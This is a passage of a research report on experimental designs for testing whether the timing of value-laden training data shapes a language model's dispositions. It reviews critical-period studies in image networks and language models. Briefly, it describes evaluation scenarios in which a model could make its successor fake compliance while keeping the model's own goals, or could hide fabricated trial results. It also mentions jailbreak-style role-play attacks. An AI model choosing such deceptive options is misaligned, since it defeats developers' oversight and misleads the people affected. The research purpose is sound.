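# Experimental designs for detecting critical periods for dispositions in language models

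## What a critical period for a disposition would be

A critical period is a window of development in which an experience has a lasting effect that the same experience at another time can neither produce nor undo. Biologists know the pattern best from animal vision. In a language model, development is training and experience is the text in the training data, so a critical period would mean that it matters when the model trains on a given text. AI safety is most concerned with value-laden text, which is anything that shows or states how one ought to act, such as refusals, moral reflections, and stories about how an AI behaved. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, point out that developers typically introduce an assistant's values only at the end of training, after the model has acquired most of its knowledge and abilities. If there is an early critical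 period for refusing harmful requests, or for ranking truthfulness above other values, the end of training is too late to introduce them. If there is none, developers can leave values to the end and revise them without training a new model from scratch.

### The training pipeline

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on one batch of text. Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage, and it uses general text, mostly from the web. Post-training comes last and turns the model into an assistant. The model is first trained to imitate example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning) and then, in many pipelines, learns from pairs of better and worse answers or from rewards. For example, in *Alignment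 Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion weights in this order, using 500 billion tokens of web text, 50 billion tokens of midtraining, about 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning and 270,000 preference pairs.

Midtraining, the stage between pretraining and posttraining, has no settled definition. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, define midtraining as any intermediate phase that mixes specialised text, such as code or mathematics, into the general stream. They cite models in which it takes up from 2% to 20% of training. Minder and colleagues use the word for the final part of pretraining, while the learning rate falls. In the pipeline of Tice and colleagues, midtraining starts with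 a refreshed learning rate. Two studies of midtraining may therefore have inserted their data under quite different conditions.

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In the warmup-stable-decay schedule, it rises briefly, stays at its peak for most of the run and then drops steeply during the cooldown. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) explains that the prediction error falls much faster during the cooldown than before it, so developers place the data they care most about there. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes the same practice, and *ReMiT* (2026) puts the learning rate close to zero at the end of the stage. Late data therefore usually arrives while the updates are shrinking, and a simple comparison of early and late exposure can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the learning rate.

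A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. An experimenter with a series of checkpoints can test the same model at many stages of training, or restart training from one checkpoint several times with different data.

### Dispositions and how to measure them

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. It differs from knowledge and ability. A model may know how to make a poison and be able to explain the steps clearly, yet still decline to do so. Tice and colleagues define a closely related concept, the alignment prior, as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model (one without post-training) draws from when a prompt casts it as a particular character. A single answer is weak evidence about a distribution, so researchers test the model in many situations and count how often each behaviour occurs.

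For refusals, researchers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, plain or disguised, with which a model complies. Minder and colleagues average it over eight benchmarks. Some make the request directly, some use role-play or persuasive rewording, and two search for wording that works on the model under attack. In most of these tests, the researchers sample five answers per request and count a success if any of them is harmful, which makes the test harsher than a single try. Base models need a different test because they continue text and do not yet answer requests. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave base models the opening of a harmful text and checked whether they completed it. A model can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses too much. SafeLM, an outside model that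 Minder and colleagues compared with their own small models, resisted attacks better but refused 33.2% of benign prompts, while theirs refused between 13.6% and 17.2%.

Researchers test values differently, by making the model choose between two actions, because a model can rank truthfulness above care without ever facing a harmful request. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned action and one tempting misaligned action. In one scenario, the model designs the training of its successor and must decide whether the successor will hold the developers' goals or hold the model's own while pretending to comply. They asked each question in eight formats, with the answers in both orders, because small changes in wording and order can affect a model's choice. Minder and colleagues used two-choice dilemmas from an existing set, AIRiskDilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI discovers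 fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and either reports them or hides them so that patients keep the drug. Each choice favours some values over others, and the researchers used many such choices to compute scores for 16 values with Elo, the chess rating system.

Small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely about a dilemma, so Minder and colleagues compare the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each option and treat the likelier option as its preference. This gives an answer for every question at every checkpoint, but it measures behavior less directly, since a preference between two printed options may not carry over to what a model does in a long task with tools. Answering multiple-choice questions is also a separate skill, so Tice and colleagues added a billion tokens of them to midtraining to make their models familiar with the format. A claim about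 a critical period has to specify both the disposition and the test, because the choice of measure can change the conclusion about timing. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, refusals and value choices responded differently to early exposure.

### Critical and sensitive periods

In 1963 Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel reported that after they sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut for three months, cells in its visual cortex came to favour the other eye. This preference lasted indefinitely, even after the closed eye was reopened and both eyes received equal input. According to *Brief localised monocular deprivation in adults alters binocular rivalry predominance retinotopically*, an adult cat whose eye stayed closed for a year showed no such shift. *Against cortical reorganisation* makes the weaker claim that the adult was "far less affected".

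Writers often use "critical period" and "sensitive period" interchangeably, and *Shifting Developmental Trajectories During Critical Periods of Brain Formation* finds no scientific consensus yet on how they differ. Most attempts distinguish them by permanence. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* follows the neuroscientist Eric Knudsen in holding that an animal that misses a key experience in a sensitive period can recover with great effort, perhaps only in part, whereas the effects of a critical period are irreversible. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, go further and argue that the only defining feature of a critical period is its closure, with the permanence that follows.

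Epidemiologists who study how childhood exposures affect later health define critical periods using only exposures and outcomes, which makes their definition easier to apply to experiments. According to *The relationship between type, timing and duration of exposure*, an exposure during a critical period has an effect that later experience does not change, and the same exposure outside that period adds no risk. In a sensitive period, the exposure has a stronger effect than at other times, when it still has some effect. According to *A life course approach to reproductive health*, the two are often difficult to tell apart, and sensitive periods are probably more common in behavioural development. If language models resemble children in this respect, which nobody has shown, we should expect sensitive periods for dispositions to be more common than critical ones.

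These definitions by exposure do not assume a particular mechanism. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) likewise uses "critical period effects" to mean the observable consequences of the age of exposure, and leaves open what causes them.

### Onset, dose and horizon

Let *s* be the onset, the number of tokens on which the model has already trained when the exposure begins. The exposure lasts for *ℓ* tokens, of which a share *w* is value-laden, so the dose is *d* = *wℓ*. Then come *h* tokens of ordinary training, the horizon, before the test. Let *η* stand for the learning rate. Write *Y*(*s*, *d*, *h*, *η*) for the model's score on some measure of the disposition, with higher scores meaning more of it, and *Y*₀ for the score of a control model that trained for equally long, on the same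 schedule, with ordinary text in place of the value-laden text. The effect of the exposure is the difference:

*E*(*s*, *d*, *h*, *η*) = *Y*(*s*, *d*, *h*, *η*) − *Y*₀

Suppose *s* lies inside the supposed window and *s*′ outside it. The critical-period claim then has these parts:

- Equal dose, unequal effect: *E*(*s*, *d*, *h*, *η*) is larger than *E*(*s*′, *d*, *h*, *η*).
- The difference lasts: it does not shrink towards zero as *h* grows.
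- No recovery: further value-laden training outside the window does not bring the second model level with the first, and equal training on opposing data does not take the first model's disposition away.

A sensitive period satisfies the first condition but fails the last. Some larger dose *d*′ outside the window has the same effect as *d* inside it, and the ratio *d*′/*d* measures how much more training is needed outside the window. At a ratio of 3, the same effect takes three times as many tokens. Since no experiment can try every dose, a finding of "no recovery" holds only up to the largest dose and the longest horizon tested.

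Both sides of the comparison need the same learning rate during the exposure, *η*, and the same model size. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found that when models train on different kinds of data one after another, smaller models suffer more from primacy bias, the hold that early data keeps over later learning. Larger models appeared to learn the later material with units that overlapped less with those the early data had shaped most. The paper studied data in general, not dispositions, but its findings give a reason to doubt that a window found in a small model has the same width in a large one.

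Now to the problem that every design runs into. Each token of a run falls before, during or after the exposure, so the three stretches add up to the total *T*:

*s* + *ℓ* + *h* = *T*

Suppose a training run of 100 billion tokens includes an exposure of 10 billion tokens, all of them value-laden. If the exposure begins at once, 90 billion tokens of ordinary training follow it, but if it begins after 70 billion tokens, only 20 billion follow. To give both runs a horizon of 20 billion tokens after the exposure, an experimenter has to stop the first run at 30 billion. The onset cannot move while both the horizon and the total stay fixed, unless the experimenter spreads the value-laden tokens over a longer stretch of training, which keeps the dose at 10 billion but lowers its concentration.

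| Held fixed | Onset 0 | Onset 40 billion | Onset 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total 100 billion, exposure 10 billion | Horizon 90 billion | Horizon 50 billion | Horizon 20 billion |
| Horizon 20 billion, exposure 10 billion | Total 30 billion | Total 70 billion | Total 100 billion |
| Total 100 billion, horizon 20 billion, dose 10 billion | Exposure 80 billion, 12.5% value-laden | Exposure 40 billion, 25% value-laden | Exposure 10 billion, 100% value-laden |

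When total training is fixed, a model trained on the disposition early has far more time to forget it than one trained on it late. Forgetting therefore favors late training, so an early advantage in such a sweep is good evidence against forgetting as the explanation. A late advantage is hard to interpret because forgetting could also produce it.

If the horizon is fixed, the models have had different amounts of total training when they are tested, and a model trained on 30 billion tokens may choose badly in a dilemma because it cannot understand it. Comparing the model for each onset with a control trained for the same length removes part of this problem. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) used a fixed horizon for its image classifiers, which all received the same amount of training on clean images after a period of training on blurred ones.

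Thinning the dose also changes its concentration, which can have its own effects. Liu and colleagues mixed code into the pretraining of small models and varied both the starting point and the share of code. A share of 80% gave the best results on code when it began early, but when it began after 105 billion of 128 billion tokens, it did substantially worse than a share of 10%. Because concentration and onset interacted, one cannot assume that equal doses at different concentrations are equal exposures. The exposure in the third row also runs from the first token to the eighty-billionth, so it is hardly an early one.

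Post-training continues training after *T*. Experimenters can give every model the same post-training, which lengthens every horizon by the same amount. But post-training data usually includes refusals and other value-laden examples, so it also adds to the dose and may narrow a difference left by pretraining.

### Rival explanations

Suppose two models differ in a disposition and also in when they trained on the value-laden data. Four explanations compete with a critical period:

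- Larger dose: the model with the earlier start simply trained on more value-laden text.
- Recency: the model with the later exposure has had less time to forget it.
- Larger updates early on: the same text moved the weights further because the learning rate was higher.
- A model too weak early on: the text arrived before the model could learn the disposition from it.

When an exposure continues to the end of the run, starting it earlier also increases the total amount. Sam and colleagues started their safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens, so the runs with earlier starts included more safety data.

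Recency and update size are harder to separate, because both follow from how the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, combines its steps. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured fully trained models' error on the batches from each point of training. They treat the final weights as a running average of past updates, in which each update's share depends on the learning rate at the time and on how far later training has diluted it. The timescale of that average mostly determined how the error varied with a batch's position in training. A final model can therefore fit text from one stretch of training better than text from another without having had a critical period.

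The fourth explanation predicts a late advantage. Sam and colleagues raise a version of it, worrying that very early safety data could reach a model before it has learned basic linguistic structure. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) suggests that any such phase is short. Persona vectors are directions in a model's internal activity that strengthen a character trait in its output when researchers add them to that activity. In the open model OLMo-3, they had formed by about 0.22% of pretraining, with a separate onset for each trait. But OLMo-3 trained on more than 5 trillion tokens, so 0.22% is at least 11 billion. If the onset depends on the absolute number of tokens, an exposure over the first 10 billion tokens of a 100-billion-token run could end before the model has a trait for it to strengthen.

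A null result from that early period would still need careful interpretation, because the measure might have missed an effect. Gorzek and Trachtenberg argue that vision researchers spent half a century looking for what "opens" the critical period because their standard measure, the balance between the two eyes, showed little effect of experience in the first week after the eyes open. That balance has no clear link to what an animal can see, and they argue that vision was shaping the cortex all along.

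## Blurred images: the original deficit-and-removal experiment

Achille and colleagues modelled their experiment on infant cataracts. A cataract clouds the lens of the eye, and if surgeons remove it too late, the child's sight in that eye may stay poor. To imitate this in a neural network, the researchers trained it on corrupted images for a time, then on normal images for much longer, and measured the damage that remained. Several later studies reuse this deficit-then-removal design.

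### Blur in the first epochs

The network was a convolutional classifier, which detects local patterns in an image and combines them layer by layer to identify the object. It was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. For the first *t*₀ epochs (passes through the training images), the researchers shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it back, which destroys fine detail but leaves colours and coarse shapes. Every run, including the control with *t*₀ = 0, then had 160 epochs of training on sharp images.

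If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher than the control's, up to three times as high. Achille and colleagues conclude that no amount of further training repairs this damage, although their evidence covers only 160 epochs. The damage was also visible in the network's first layer, which normally develops filters that respond to fine detail. After a long period of blur, it had only smooth filters, and it kept them when the sharp images returned.

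The effect also appeared in ResNet-18, a deeper classifier with shortcut connections between layers, and in a network without convolutions trained to recognize handwritten digits. It was larger in deeper networks. Stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, made the critical period longer and less sharp.

This design has two weaknesses as a test of timing. First, the blur always begins at epoch zero, so a network whose blur ends later has also had more of it, and the design can't separate the effects of timing and amount. Second, networks with more blur train on sharp images at lower learning rates. The learning rate started at 0.05 and fell by 3% every epoch, so a network whose blur ended at epoch 60 began training on sharp images at a rate of about 0.008, or 16% of the starting value. Every network trained on sharp images for 160 epochs, but this network's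 learning rates over those epochs add up to only 16% of the control's.

### A short deficit at different times

To separate timing from dose, Achille and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the blur always lasted 40 epochs and only its onset varied. They define the network's sensitivity at epoch *t* as the rise in final test error that a deficit of *k* epochs causes when it begins at *t*:

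*S*ₖ(*t*) = (final error with blur from *t* to *t* + *k*) − (final error without blur)

The network was most sensitive to blur that began around epoch 30, while its accuracy was still rising fast. Blur that began after accuracy had levelled off did little or no harm. The sensitivity curve resembles one that Carl Olson and Ralph Freeman obtained by depriving kittens of sight in one eye for 10 to 12 days at different ages.

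This timing sweep with a fixed dose is better evidence for a window than the first experiment. Recency can't explain the result, because it would make the latest deficits the most harmful. The learning rate remains a problem, since at epoch 100 it had fallen to about 5% of its starting value and the blurred images could hardly move the weights. But the size of the updates during the blur can't be all that mattered, because sensitivity would then have been highest at epoch zero.

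Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, also slid a 50-epoch window along training, but inside it they switched on a technique that helps a network generalise to new images. Weight decay raised final accuracy by 1.92 points when the window began at epoch zero and by only 0.24 points when it began at epoch 50. Data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images, had about the same effect whenever they applied it. Both sweeps used the same falling learning rate, so the schedule alone can't have determined how the effect varied with timing. The critical period depended on the technique as well as on the age of the network.

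This kind of sweep needs a full training run for every onset. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes finding the critical period within a single run by estimating how well the network is generalising at each stage.

### Fisher information

Achille and colleagues also looked for a property of the weights that would explain the window. They chose the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output depends on its weights. Write *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) for the probability that a network with weights *w* gives to label *y* for image *x*. The Fisher information matrix is

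*F* = 𝔼[ ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) · ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*)ᵀ ]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and 𝔼 is an average over the images in the data set and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. If a small change *δ* is made to the weights, the output probabilities shift by an amount roughly proportional to *δ*ᵀ*Fδ*. A weight with low Fisher information can therefore change a good deal with little effect on the output. The full matrix is too large to compute for a real network, so the researchers tracked its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries:

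tr(*F*) = 𝔼[ ‖∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*)‖² ]

This number rose steeply at first and then fell once accuracy began to level off, even though accuracy kept improving slowly. The researchers interpret the rise as the formation of strong connections and the fall as the removal of redundant ones. Sensitivity to blur followed the same curve. They propose that as the Fisher information falls, the network loses "information plasticity", the ability to move information from one layer to another.

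The results for individual layers fit this account. In a network trained on sharp images, the middle layers carried most of the information. Blur shifted it towards the top layers, because the blurred images had no fine structure for the middle layers to process. The middle layers regained part of their share if the blur ended early, but the distribution hardly changed if it ended late. Achille and colleagues compare learning to crossing a narrow pass into a valley. In their analogy, a network that has already crossed when the data change stays in the wrong valley.

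The evidence for this mechanism is correlational. The researchers matched the two curves using an exponential function with three free constants, but they did not alter the Fisher information directly to see whether the critical period shifted. Blur had raised the Fisher information and lowered accuracy, whereas in Golatkar and colleagues' networks, a higher peak of Fisher information went with better final accuracy, at a correlation of 0.92. An experimenter could record the trace during a language-model run with little extra computation, but its value alone wouldn't show whether the model was in a critical period.

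### Flipped images, shuffled labels and noise

Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with every photograph upside down and, in separate runs, with the class labels permuted, so that the correct answer for a cat might be "ship". The networks quickly regained the control's accuracy once the normal images or labels returned. The researchers call these high-level changes. An upside-down photograph still contains the same kinds of edges and textures, and new labels require a change only in the last layer. Flipping the images also did not change how Fisher information was distributed across the layers.

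Replacing every image with random noise did lasting damage, but less than blur did. Noise contains no information about photographs, so the network has little to unlearn, whereas a network trained on blurred photographs wrongly learns that images have no fine structure. Achille and colleagues see a parallel in kittens raised in the dark, whose critical period lasts longer.

*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) tested 17 kinds of corruption at moderate strength. Changes in brightness or colour saturation left no gap in accuracy. Fog, snow and motion blur left a gap of less than two percentage points, while pixelation and JPEG compression left larger gaps. Gaussian noise, which was laid over the images but left them partly visible, did more harm at moderate strength than pixelation or Gaussian blur when it lasted for 140 epochs. At high strength,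 it did less harm than either. The ranking of two corruptions can therefore reverse with severity, so it is risky to generalise from a single severity.

### What this predicts for dispositions

A disposition looks more like the labels than like the fine detail. A model has to recognise harmful requests before it can reliably refuse them, and once it recognises them, refusing or complying may be only a matter of which output follows. If so, the results for shuffled labels predict that late value-laden data can do everything that early data can. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) gives this some support. In its experiments, fine-tuning corrupted the circuit a language model uses to work out which person a sentence refers to, and further fine-tuning on the original data restored both the performance and a similar circuit. But the model had already finished pretraining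 when it was corrupted, so the result shows only that late damage is reversible.

The prediction fails if a disposition needs features of its own. To avoid subtle deception, for example, a model may need an internal distinction between misleading someone and merely leaving something out. If that distinction rarely helps the model predict ordinary text, the model may rely on a coarser one, much as the blurred network relied on smooth filters. A model that receives value-laden data late is also more like the network trained on blurred images than one trained on noise, because it has already trained on web text full of people, and fictional AIs, behaving well and badly. It may have learned something from that text that later data has to displace.

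There is also reason to doubt that a language model would have a window like the one for blur, even for low-level features. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on pairs of video frames. During the deficit, the two frames came from unrelated videos. When the network was learning to name the action in the video, an early deficit lowered its final accuracy by up to 20%. The same deficit did far less harm when the network learned to fill in hidden patches of the frames and was then briefly trained on the action labels. Language models also learn by predicting missing parts of their input, so perhaps they are similarly robust. However, Kleinman and colleagues attribute the robustness to one frame helping to fill in the other, and next-token prediction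 does not obviously force a model to connect value-laden text with the rest in this way.

The training that follows also differs. Sharp photographs with correct labels always push a classifier towards better vision, so any lasting damage has persisted despite constant pressure to repair it. Ordinary text applies no such steady pressure for or against refusing. A disposition might fade because the text doesn't reinforce it, or last because the text doesn't counteract it, so either outcome would be weaker evidence about a critical period than it is for a classifier.

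The experiment also covers only part of the definition of a critical period. It tests whether later good data can make up for an early lack of it, but not whether early good data protects a network that later trains on bad data and is then tested without repair. The untested case is the one that matters to a developer who fears that someone will fine-tune away a model's refusals.

### Competing pathways in deep linear networks

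Achille and colleagues showed that a critical period exists but didn't fully explain it. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) looked for the simplest network that still has one. The layers of a deep linear network only multiply and add, so together they can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't. But the deep network learns differently, because its layers multiply one another and how fast one layer changes depends on the current strength of the others.

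Their first model has two pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs add up. Each pattern in the data has a strength *S* that the network must reproduce, and the pathways contribute *a* and *b* towards it. If all the layers within a pathway start out equally strong, the equations in the paper reduce to

d*a*/d*t* ∝ *D* · *a*^(2 − 2/*D*) · (*S* − *a* − *b*)

where *D* is the number of layers in each pathway. The equation for *b* is the same with *a* and *b* exchanged. The bracket is the error that remains, and both pathways share it. The factor before it depends on the pathway's own strength. With one layer the exponent is zero, so both pathways grow at the same speed however strong they are. With two layers, each grows in proportion to its own strength, so their ratio never changes. With three or more, the stronger pathway pulls ahead.

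Suppose *S* is 10, and pathway B stays blocked at a strength of 0.01 while pathway A grows to 1. The experimenter then unblocks B, and training continues until no error remains. Solving the equations gives these final strengths:

| Layers per pathway | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 9.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

In the deeper networks, pathway B never catches up because pathway A has removed the error B would have learned from, although B itself has not become less plastic. A late block has no such effect because the two pathways have already divided the pattern between them, leaving no error for either to learn from.

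The simulations closely matched the theory. In a network with four layers per pathway, only pathway A learned the patterns when pathway B was blocked for the first 150 epochs. A block of the same length starting at epoch 400 affected only the weaker patterns, which the network had not yet learned, and one starting at epoch 750 had almost no effect. Kleinman and colleagues also reproduced a classic experiment by Ray Guillery, who sutured one eye of an animal and damaged a small part of the retina in the other. In the simulation, the blocked pathway later learned exactly the pattern that the open pathway had lost.

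This network used a constant learning rate, so its critical period did not come from learning-rate decay. But its overall output was the same at the end of every run, whichever pathway had done the learning, so a test of accuracy would have missed the critical period. An experiment on dispositions could miss an effect in the same way if early and late value-laden data produced the same answers by different internal routes. Further training on opposing data might reveal the difference if one route is easier to disrupt.

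Kleinman and colleagues used a second model to look for an effect on performance. It fills in the missing entries of a table with 100 rows and 100 columns. The complexity of a table is its rank, the number of independent patterns needed to build it. They trained the network on entries from a table of rank 10 and then switched to one of rank 5, with 2,000 of the 10,000 entries visible. Networks with two or three layers had a larger final error than networks trained only on the second table, and the error grew with the time spent on the first. A network with one layer was unaffected. Three-layer networks given 3,000 or 4,000 entries were also unaffected, because that was enough to identify the correct table regardless of their earlier training. Starting with a simpler table than the final one also did no harm. This last result does not fit easily with the original experiment, since blurred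 photographs are, if anything, simpler than sharp ones.

If language models behave similarly, early data should matter most where later data leaves several solutions open. Pretraining data is plentiful, but little of it settles how a model should act in unusual situations, so a model could have a critical period for some dispositions but none for grammar. This extrapolates from a table with 10,000 cells. The scale of the initial weights also matters. In Kleinman and colleagues' experiments, networks with smaller initial weights tolerated a longer deficit before it did harm, but deficits beyond that point did more damage. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita and Locatello, 2026) also analyses simple linear networks and finds that smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let a network keep refining its pretrained features during fine-tuning. Kleinman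 and colleagues had reported in their 2022 paper that deep linear networks eventually discard a poor early solution, but ordinary nonlinear ones do not.

### Resetting the learning rate

The main challenge to the original experiment comes from Pawlak, who replicated it with ResNet-18. Accuracy was about one percentage point lower than in the original, but a long period of blur again left a lasting gap. The gap almost closed when Pawlak reset the learning rate to its initial value of 0.1 as the sharp images returned, instead of letting it continue to fall. The higher the rate after the deficit, the better the network recovered. Networks whose blur ended at epoch 20 or 40 recovered less well when restarted at 0.001 than under the ordinary schedule, which would have had them at 0.054 or 0.030, respectively.

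Achille and colleagues repeated their experiment at a constant learning rate and still found a critical period, over a longer stretch of training. They concluded that the falling rate in their main experiment could not be the explanation. But their constant rate was 0.001, and the falling schedule, which started at 0.05, would have taken about 128 epochs to get that low.

| Experiment | Learning rate during the blur | Learning rate afterwards | Lasting gap |
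|---|---|---|---|
| Achille and colleagues, main run | From 0.05, falling 3% per epoch | Keeps falling | Yes |
| Achille and colleagues, constant rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | Yes, over a longer timescale |
| Pawlak, replication | From 0.1, falling 3% per epoch | Keeps falling | Yes |
| Pawlak, reset | From 0.1, falling 3% per epoch | Back to 0.1 | Almost none |

The two results are compatible. The constant-rate run shows that a network can have a critical period without any decay in its learning rate. Pawlak's reset shows that the damage is mostly repairable if the steps after the deficit are large enough. A network trained at a constant rate of 0.001 never takes large steps, so it cannot undo what it learned first. The constant-rate run was also an imperfect control. Golatkar and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original experiment, used the same constant rate in their own study and called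 the outcome inconclusive because the test error was almost twice that of the falling schedules.

By this report's definitions, whether the window for blur is critical therefore depends on the learning-rate schedule. It is critical under the original schedule, where 160 epochs of sharp images do not repair the damage. If the learning rate is reset, the same training nearly repairs it, so the window is at most a sensitive period. Any claim about a language model needs the same qualification, and language models' schedules vary widely. The midtraining of Tice and colleagues refreshes the learning rate and so is closer to Pawlak's reset, while training on value-laden data during a cooldown is closer to the original experiment.

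The reason large steps help is less certain. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, suggest that training begins with exploration, in which large and noisy updates move the network between regions of solutions, and ends with refinement inside one region. Early training makes the network insensitive to irrelevant variation in its input, so its later updates are less noisy and it explores less. Raising the learning rate magnifies the noise that remains. *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019) suggests another explanation, that a large initial rate keeps the network from memorising noisy examples at the expense of learning more complex patterns.

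### Warm-starting as a deficit

Similar damage can occur when nothing is wrong with a network's early data. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) warm-started a ResNet-18 by training it on half of the CIFAR-10 training images until it had learned them, and then on all of them. It reached 51.7% accuracy on new images, compared with 56.2% for a network trained on all the images from the start, although both fitted their training images equally well. Even a few epochs on the smaller set caused a gap. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, showed no significant gap.

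Pawlak treats warm-starting as another deficit. Networks that began with only 1,000 images, 2% of the training set, ended up further behind than networks that began with blurred ones, even after 160 epochs on the full set. Resetting the learning rate closed this gap. Berariu and colleagues had earlier reduced the warm-start gap substantially by increasing the learning rate tenfold. A small set of value-laden documents, repeated many times early in a language model's training, could therefore do damage through repetition alone. Control models should train on an equally small set of neutral documents, also repeated many times.

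Large learning rates may close the gap by erasing what the network learned in the first phase. Ash and Adams tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size, and some closed the gap. But those networks took about as long to train as new ones, and their final weights bore little relation to their weights at the start of the second phase. If Pawlak's reset works the same way, a learning rate high enough to undo a bad start could also erase good early training, so a developer who raised it late in training to instil new values might lose the values the model had learned early.

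Ash and Adams found a gentler remedy called shrink and perturb. Before each new phase, they multiply all the weights by a number between zero and one and add a little random noise. The network keeps most of what it has learned, and its accuracy recovers. Periodic resets serve a similar purpose in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that networks lost their ability to keep learning mostly at the very start of training, and that the loss after each later reset was milder. If only the age of the weights mattered, every reset should bring back the full loss.

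### Deficits in a few classes

Pawlak also blurred the images of only some classes and left the others sharp throughout. After the blur ended, the networks still confused the affected classes with similar ones. When five of the ten classes had been blurred, the networks often confused those classes with the five sharp ones, in both directions, but did not confuse the sharp classes with one another. Overall accuracy could still remain high. If one class in ten loses ten points of accuracy, the average falls by one point, which is easy to dismiss as noise between runs. Pawlak adds that such deficits respond less well to changes in the learning rate, but the published comparison is between networks with and without the deficit and does not test a reset.

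Averages over safety benchmarks can hide a deficit in the same way. Suppose a model that sees value-laden data late in training learns to refuse direct requests for weapons but not the same requests inside a role-play. An attack success rate averaged over eight benchmarks, like that of Minder and colleagues, might barely change. An experimenter would find the difference only by comparing early and late exposure on each kind of request separately.

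## Delaying a second language in language models

Language is the best-known case of a critical period in humans. Children who move to a new country usually master its language, while people who arrive as adults tend to keep an accent and make more grammatical errors. Children who emigrate can also forget their first language entirely, which rarely happens to adults. Korean-born adoptees in France no longer recognised Korean as adults, though some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years. Constantinescu and colleagues looked for both patterns in language models and found neither. Their study is more relevant to dispositions than the image experiments are, because their models learned from text.

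### German or Finnish first, English second

The researchers trained two small transformers from scratch. GPT-2, with 137 million weights, predicts the next token, and RoBERTa, with 125 million, predicts hidden ones. Each model learned English and either German, which is closely related to English, or Finnish, which is unrelated. Each language had 600 million tokens of film subtitles, books and Wikipedia articles. The models trained on this data six times, for a total of 3.6 billion tokens per language.

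Three tests measured the models' English. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better. BLiMP contains 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", and a model passes an item if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. GLUE is a set of comprehension tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on every task before scoring it.

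| Schedule | English as the second language | English as the first language |
|---|---|---|
| English only, with twice the English text | Best | Keeps improving |
| Both languages from the start | Level with the next row or slightly worse | Same level as when English is second |
| First language, then second | Behind English only | Almost entirely lost |
| First language, then both | Depends on the architecture | Retained |
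| First language, then second, with a penalty on changing the weights | Much worse | Partly retained |

Comparing the second and third rows tests for a critical period. Models that trained on English from the start did not end with better English than those that began it after 3.6 billion tokens of German or Finnish, as they would have if they resembled people. In RoBERTa, they did noticeably worse. GPT-2 scored about 75% on BLiMP under both schedules, where chance is 50% and human agreement is 89%. The researchers then trained for 48 passes per language to give the first language more time to become entrenched. The gap between the schedules narrowed, but delaying English still did no harm.

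The choice of first language made little difference either. In a smaller experiment with eleven first languages, English perplexity was slightly better after a related language, but BLiMP scores showed no such pattern. Training first on Java, a programming language, helped English grammar more than training first on most human languages did.

This is good evidence against a large, human-like penalty for starting late, but weaker evidence against a small one. Both schedules included the same amount of English, but a model that learned the two languages together was still training on German or Finnish in half of its last batches, while a model that learned them in turn had just finished 3.6 billion tokens of pure English. Recency therefore favoured the late start and could have hidden a modest benefit of an early one. The researchers also tested English as soon as English training ended, so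 the comparison shows how well models learn English early or late, but not which schedule's English would last longer.

Resetting the learning rate could also have contributed to the null result, as Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge. The rate fell during training, and they returned it to its peak when the second language began, as developers usually do for fine-tuning. This may have restored some of the models' plasticity, as a similar reset did for Pawlak's image classifiers.

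### Losing the first language

To see what happens to a language after exposure stops, the researchers reversed the order and trained on English first. The models lost English rapidly once German or Finnish replaced it, and by the end they had forgotten almost all of it, as measured by perplexity. The loss was still substantial with eight times as much training on the first language. Models that continued training on English alongside the new language kept all of their English.

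The researchers got a human-like pattern only by adding one to the training. They used elastic weight consolidation, a method for reducing forgetting, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier learning. Apart from constant factors, the model then minimises

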